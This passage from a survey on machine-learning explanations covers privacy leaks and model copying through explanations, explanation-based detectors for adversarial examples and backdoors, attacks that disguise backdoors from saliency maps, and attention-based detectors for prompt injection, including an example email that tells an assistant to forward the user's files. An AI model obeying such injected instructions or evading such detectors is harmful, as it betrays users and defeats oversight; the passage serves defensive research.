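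The distance to a counterfactual can also hint that a record was used in training, because training may push the decision boundary away from the records the model learned from. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this and got mixed results. In one of their stronger cases, on home-equity loan data, the attack achieved an AUC of 0.679. AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set, so 0.5 is chance. When the attack wrongly flagged 1% of outside records, it correctly flagged 5.13% of training records. In several settings on Adult and a diabetes dataset, results were close to chance. Liu and colleagues reported much higher AUCs, of 0.915 to 0.931, for an attack that used explanations to decide which parts of an image to alter. But a version without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so explanations account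 for only part of the improvement.

Some explanation methods display training data. In *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026) found that all seven methods they studied allowed membership inference better than guessing. Four also allowed an attacker to extract whole training records. One of the four was DiCE, which can pick its counterfactuals from the training data to keep them realistic. A rejected applicant might then receive the details of a real customer who got a loan. A company can avoid this leak by generating artificial counterfactuals instead.

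People whose records were never in the training data are also at risk, as the SHAP calculation for the loan showed. *SoK* reports that Toma and Kikuchi proved this kind of exact recovery for linear regression with exact Shapley values. Luo and colleagues developed an approximate version for more complex models. Their attacker submits many inputs to learn how data and Shapley values correspond, then obtains another customer's explanation and uses it to estimate that person's data. They demonstrated the attack on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Features that were more important to the decision were easier to recover.

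Removing a sensitive feature from the model does not fully prevent attackers from inferring it. Duddu and Boutet inferred attributes such as race and sex from explanations even when the model had never received those attributes, because other features were correlated with them. In their experiments, guesses based on explanations alone were better than guesses based on predictions alone.

### Matching defences to what they protect

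Differentially private training adds noise so that no single record can have much effect on the finished model. This limits membership inference, and the guarantee also covers explanations computed from that model alone, but not automatically those that draw on other real records, such as the comparison data used by SHAP. *SoK* also stresses that private training does not stop attackers from copying the model or recovering a new applicant's record. Liu and colleagues found that practical settings for private training reduced membership inference but could seriously damage both accuracy and the quality of explanations.

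A service can add noise to the explanations instead. Ezzeddine and colleagues built differential privacy into a counterfactual generator, which brought an attacker's success at copying the model closer to what it would be without counterfactuals. The noise may make the advice to applicants less precise. The service could also return fewer counterfactuals, since Aïvodji and colleagues found that returning several varied ones per query made copies more faithful. But applicants would then have fewer options to choose from, which would make the counterfactuals less useful to them.

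Adding noise to explanations protects a model only if it hides the information the attacker uses. *SoK* describes an extraction attack by Yan and colleagues that lost at most 0.65 percentage points of accuracy when the service altered its explanations. Benhmida and colleagues had more success against membership inference. By clipping, masking and adding noise to explanations, they reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95% while losing at most 3.3% of the explanations' usefulness on average. Their results are weak evidence about model copying because the measures targeted membership inference. An attacker may also be able to average out the noise by requesting the same explanation repeatedly.

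A defense that protects predictions can leave explanations exposed. MemGuard alters a model's confidence scores to disrupt membership inference but leaves feature attributions unchanged. Liu and colleagues' attack still achieved AUCs of 0.872 to 0.885 against it with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of saliency map. If a company switches off explanations, attackers can still generate their own by running LIME on its predictions. ExpProof's proofs keep a model's weights secret, but they cannot hide what the certified explanations reveal.

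Query limits make copying slower and more expensive, especially for attacks that need thousands of answers, but they do little to protect a linear model that a single counterfactual can expose. Monitoring for suspicious patterns is also difficult. Aïvodji and colleagues choose all their queries in advance, so these can look like ordinary applications, and an attacker could spread them over many accounts.

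Stored explanations need separate protection, because someone who steals a customer's report may already have made all the queries they need under their own name. A lender should protect a customer's SHAP values as carefully as the customer's income and debt. *SoK* recommends encrypting reports, restricting and recording access to them, and limiting how long the company keeps them. These measures cannot protect a customer who posts the report online, perhaps to complain about the decision, without realising that it contains their income.

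## Using explanations to detect attacks

Defenders can also use explanations. A detector can explain each input as it arrives, compare the explanation with those of normal inputs that received the same decision, and flag the input if the explanations differ too much. For example, the lender with the backdoored scoring model could hold for review any approval that the explanation attributes mostly to the cents in the income figure. These detectors are meant for honest operators who want to catch hostile inputs, unlike Carmichael and Scheirer's KNN-CAD, which is meant to catch dishonest models.

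*When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) suggests why explanations could expose adversarial examples. An image classifier relies partly on robust features, such as a car's wheels, and partly on fragile patterns that people do not notice. A tiny change to a photo can alter the fragile patterns but not the wheels. A photo of a car altered to pass as a cat would therefore be classified as a cat mainly because of fragile patterns, while a photo of a real cat would also have a cat's robust features. An explanation of the classifier's decision should show this difference.

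### Three early detectors

Fidel and colleagues computed SHAP values for the neurons in the classifier's second-to-last layer, which respond to high-level features instead of single pixels. Each CIFAR-10 photo produced 640 values, one for each combination of 64 neurons and ten classes. They then trained a small neural network to use these values to distinguish normal images from adversarial examples. Its AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. It did about as well on types of attack it had not been trained on, with AUCs of 0.965 and 0.973.

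*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used a simpler signal, the spread of the attributions. The method blanks out each value in the image in turn and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. These drops varied more in adversarial images, as measured by the gap between their 25th and 75th percentiles. This measure did not work well when the classifier was very confident in its wrong answer, so the full version also measures the spread for neurons in earlier layers.

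ML-LOO was tested on CIFAR-10 with two standard attacks: C&W, which searches for the smallest change that succeeds, and PGD, which takes many small steps within a fixed limit. With the threshold set to flag 5% of normal images by mistake, ML-LOO caught 42% of C&W examples and 77% of PGD examples when the attacks varied in confidence. The best of three rival detectors caught 17% and 45%. ML-LOO caught at least 94% of high-confidence examples but less than a quarter of low-confidence ones.

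A false-alarm rate of 5% is high when attacks are rare. If a service receives a million images and 100 of them are C&W attacks, ML-LOO would detect about 42 of the attacks and raise about 50,000 false alarms. ML-LOO also takes a lot of computation. For a colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels, the classifier has to process 3,072 altered copies, one for each value in the image.

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, looked for visible patches that change the classifier's answer on almost any image. A backdoor trigger can be such a patch, and so can a printed sticker designed to fool an untampered model. SentiNet works as follows:

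1. Use a saliency method called Grad-CAM to find the region that most influenced the prediction.
2. Remove any parts of that region that also support other likely classes.
3. Paste what remains onto 100 clean images and count how many switch to the suspect class.
4. Paste random noise of the same shape onto the clean images, to check whether the region causes errors simply by covering things up.

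SentiNet treats a region as suspicious if it changes many predictions while noise in its place leaves the classifier confident. The defender sets the threshold using only clean images, so SentiNet needs no examples of attacks.

| Attack | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in a face-recognition model | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Yellow flower on a stop sign (backdoor) | 85.0% | 13.1% |
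| Digital patch on an ordinary classifier | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Printed patch filmed beside a banana | 93.7% | 9.8% |

Each image took about 2.5 seconds. Chou and colleagues consider this acceptable for face recognition but possibly too slow for self-driving cars.

### Attackers who know about the detector

These results provide little evidence of how well the detectors would work against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to pass it. Fidel and colleagues left such attacks to future work, noting that they would be difficult because software cannot simply compute gradients through SHAP values. Yang and colleagues tested attacks that targeted the classifier and not the detector, but warned that when a detector is a neural network, as Fidel's is, an attacker with full access may be able to fool both networks at once.

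Chou and colleagues tried adaptive attacks, optimising patches both to fool the classifier and to stay out of the saliency map. These goals conflicted, and at the best balance, patches achieved both on only about 10% of images. However, semi-transparent patches covering more than 35% of the image could escape detection while fooling the classifier about 90% of the time.

Another detector failed against a much weaker attacker. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018), Guanhong Tao and colleagues proposed AmI, which protects face-recognition models. It identifies neurons that respond to features people recognise, such as eyes and noses, and makes a copy of the network with those neurons strengthened and the others weakened. If the original and the copy identify a face differently, AmI rejects the image. Tao and colleagues reported that it caught 85% to 98% of attacks in six tests.

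Carlini (2019) showed in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* that AmI is not robust. He made high-confidence adversarial examples for the original network, ignoring AmI, and kept trying until AmI's second network gave the same wrong answer. This always worked, after a median of 25 attempts. AmI therefore caught none of the final images, although it wrongly rejected 9.9% of normal ones. Carlini expected an attack designed against AmI to be much more efficient.

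In *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) replied that Carlini had tested AmI with an unsuitable value of β, which controls how much AmI strengthens the chosen neurons. At the default value of 60, they could not reproduce the original results either. AmI caught only 19% of attacks in a test where Tao and colleagues had reported 97%. Ma and colleagues matched the published figures only by choosing β separately for different attacks, with values from 8 to 19. When they lowered β to 5, AmI caught the images it had missed at 60.

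The longer version of this reply, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025), includes figures that weaken the case for AmI. Ma and Ye ran AmI on 6,705 images produced with Carlini's type of attack. The original network still classified 5,385 of these correctly, so they count those images as benign. With β at 5, AmI flagged all 1,320 successful attacks, but it also flagged 4,948 of the benign images, or 92%. Failed attack images are not ordinary photos, so AmI might raise fewer false alarms in normal use. But because AmI flagged nearly every image in this test, catching all the attacks is weak evidence that it can distinguish them from benign images.

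Ma and colleagues also object that Carlini evaluated AmI only on images it had missed. A real attacker can also discard failures and submit only the image that works, though this selection would be unfair in a test of average performance. The replies report no test of an attack designed against the new setting. They also report that AmI's results changed with the operating system and the software used to run the network, which would make AmI hard to rely on even without an attacker.

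### Attacks that control the explanation too

Adversarial examples can also be designed to produce a normal explanation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, 2018) created inputs that led a classifier to a class of their choice while keeping the saliency map close to that of the original image. They tested four kinds of explanation method on two image classifiers, with 1,000 images per classifier. The attack produced the chosen class 96–100% of the time, compared with 100% for ordinary PGD.

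Zhang and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps by dividing the area highlighted in both by the area highlighted in either. On one classifier, for two of the explanation methods, PGD's maps scored 0.21 and 0.29 against the originals, while the joint attack's maps scored 0.65 and 0.93. The attack also worked on a model that classifies skin lesions. The researchers suggest that it succeeds because an explanation describes only part of what the classifier does, so an attacker can change the prediction and the explanation separately. One of the four methods finds its map by running its own search, so they could not use gradients in the usual way, but an approximation still succeeded at least 96% of the time. The difficulty Fidel and colleagues had with SHAP gradients may therefore offer little protection.

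The attacker in these experiments had full access to the classifier and the explanation method. The attacks also transferred poorly between different kinds of explanation, so Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several kinds. They tested another type of detector, feature squeezing, which simplifies an image and checks whether the prediction changes. One version caught about 99% of the joint attacks, but at most 16.5% after the researchers adapted the attack to it, and the saliency maps remained nearly as convincing.

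An attacker who can tamper with the model has an even stronger option, which is to plant a backdoor that controls the explanation as well as the prediction. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) trained such backdoors in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*. In their full-disguise attack, the trigger changes the predicted class, but the saliency map still matches a clean model's. Their red-herring attack instead makes the explanation highlight something harmless. On CIFAR-10, the full-disguise backdoors worked on at least 99.8% of images with the trigger, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most one percentage point from 91.9%.

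Disguised backdoors defeat SentiNet at its first step, because Grad-CAM no longer highlights the trigger. Noppel and colleagues trained a classifier to separate triggered from clean images using SentiNet's measurements. It was at least 97% accurate for ordinary backdoors but at most 66.4% accurate for disguised ones, where guessing would give 50%. The test favoured the defender, who would not normally have labelled examples of the trigger. Hiding was much harder for Chou and colleagues' adaptive patches because they had to fool a network that the attacker had not tampered with.

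A disguise trained for one explanation method usually failed against others, so a defender could again compare several methods. Noppel and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an attacker could train against several methods too. They also found that disguised backdoors changed the model's weights more than ordinary ones did, which might help a defender who has a clean copy of the model for comparison.

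### Explanations for security analysts

Explanations can also go to a human analyst, who decides what to do about an alert. The analyst can check other evidence, for example by running a suspicious app in isolation, but has time to look at only a few features. In a test on Android malware, Noppel and colleagues assumed the analyst would look at ten. Their trigger was a set of ten rare web addresses, which a malware author can add to an app without affecting how it works.

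The tampered model classified every malicious app with the trigger as harmless. Of the ten features in each explanation, an average of 99.9% were ones the attackers had chosen because they are common in harmless apps. For one malicious app, the explanation without the trigger included permission to draw over other windows and a request for the phone's location. With the trigger, ordinary items such as internet access replaced both. On apps without the trigger, the model's F1 score fell only from 0.679 to 0.672, so a routine accuracy test would probably not have revealed the tampering.

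The experiment measured what an analyst would see but did not test how analysts would decide. To find out whether explanations help, researchers would need to compare how many attacks analysts catch with and without them, including attacks with falsified explanations. The danger of falsified explanations may also depend on who supplied the model. Mia and Pritom mostly failed to falsify explanations on security data by changing individual inputs, whereas Noppel and colleagues controlled the model's training.

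### Detecting prompt injection

Researchers have applied a similar idea to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. For example, an email that an assistant is asked to summarise might contain a line telling it to forward the user's files. The detectors use attention, the weights that a language model gives to earlier pieces of text as it produces the next one. Attention is part of the model rather than a separate explanation method, but it also indicates which parts of the input influenced the output.

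*Attention Tracker* (2024) rests on the observation that an injected instruction draws attention away from the user's. For each attention head, one of the many units that compute these weights, the detector calculates

focus = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

where A(I) is the attention on the user's instruction and A(D) the attention on the outside text. If a head gives 0.3 to the instruction and 0.1 to an email, its focus is 0.75. If an injection reverses those numbers, the focus falls to 0.25. The detector averages the scores of the heads that react most clearly to injections and raises an alarm if the average is too low. It needs no extra run of the model. By comparison, a defence called MELON runs each step twice, once with the user's request hidden, to see whether the model would take the same action anyway.

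The original evaluation used short, single-turn tests and reported that the method worked across datasets. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested it on AgentDojo, where a model uses tools to do tasks such as banking and attackers hide instructions in the tools' outputs. Detection was close to chance for most of the five small models tested. Kawasaki and Lee attribute this to the long, structured tool outputs. A long list of transactions may draw the model's attention away from the user's instruction whether or not it contains an attack.

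Their replacement, AttnDA, weights each head by how well it separates attacks from harmless text. It also uses heads whose attention to the user's instruction increases during an attack, which Attention Tracker leaves out. This improved detection when the training data came from the same setting as the test, but detectors trained in other settings still performed poorly on AgentDojo. *AlignSentinel* (2026) also replaces the single threshold with a trained classifier, which uses the full pattern of attention between the instruction and the other text. All of these detectors need access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an ordinary online interface cannot run them itself.

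Kawasaki and Lee report AUC instead of false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold. Their AgentDojo test had 51 samples, too few to measure a false-alarm rate as low as 1%. An assistant that reads thousands of harmless emails a day might need an even lower rate. They also used 272 attacks from a competition in which people adapted their injections to beat an email assistant. Those attacks predate AttnDA, so they do not test it against an attacker who tries to keep the model's attention pattern normal.
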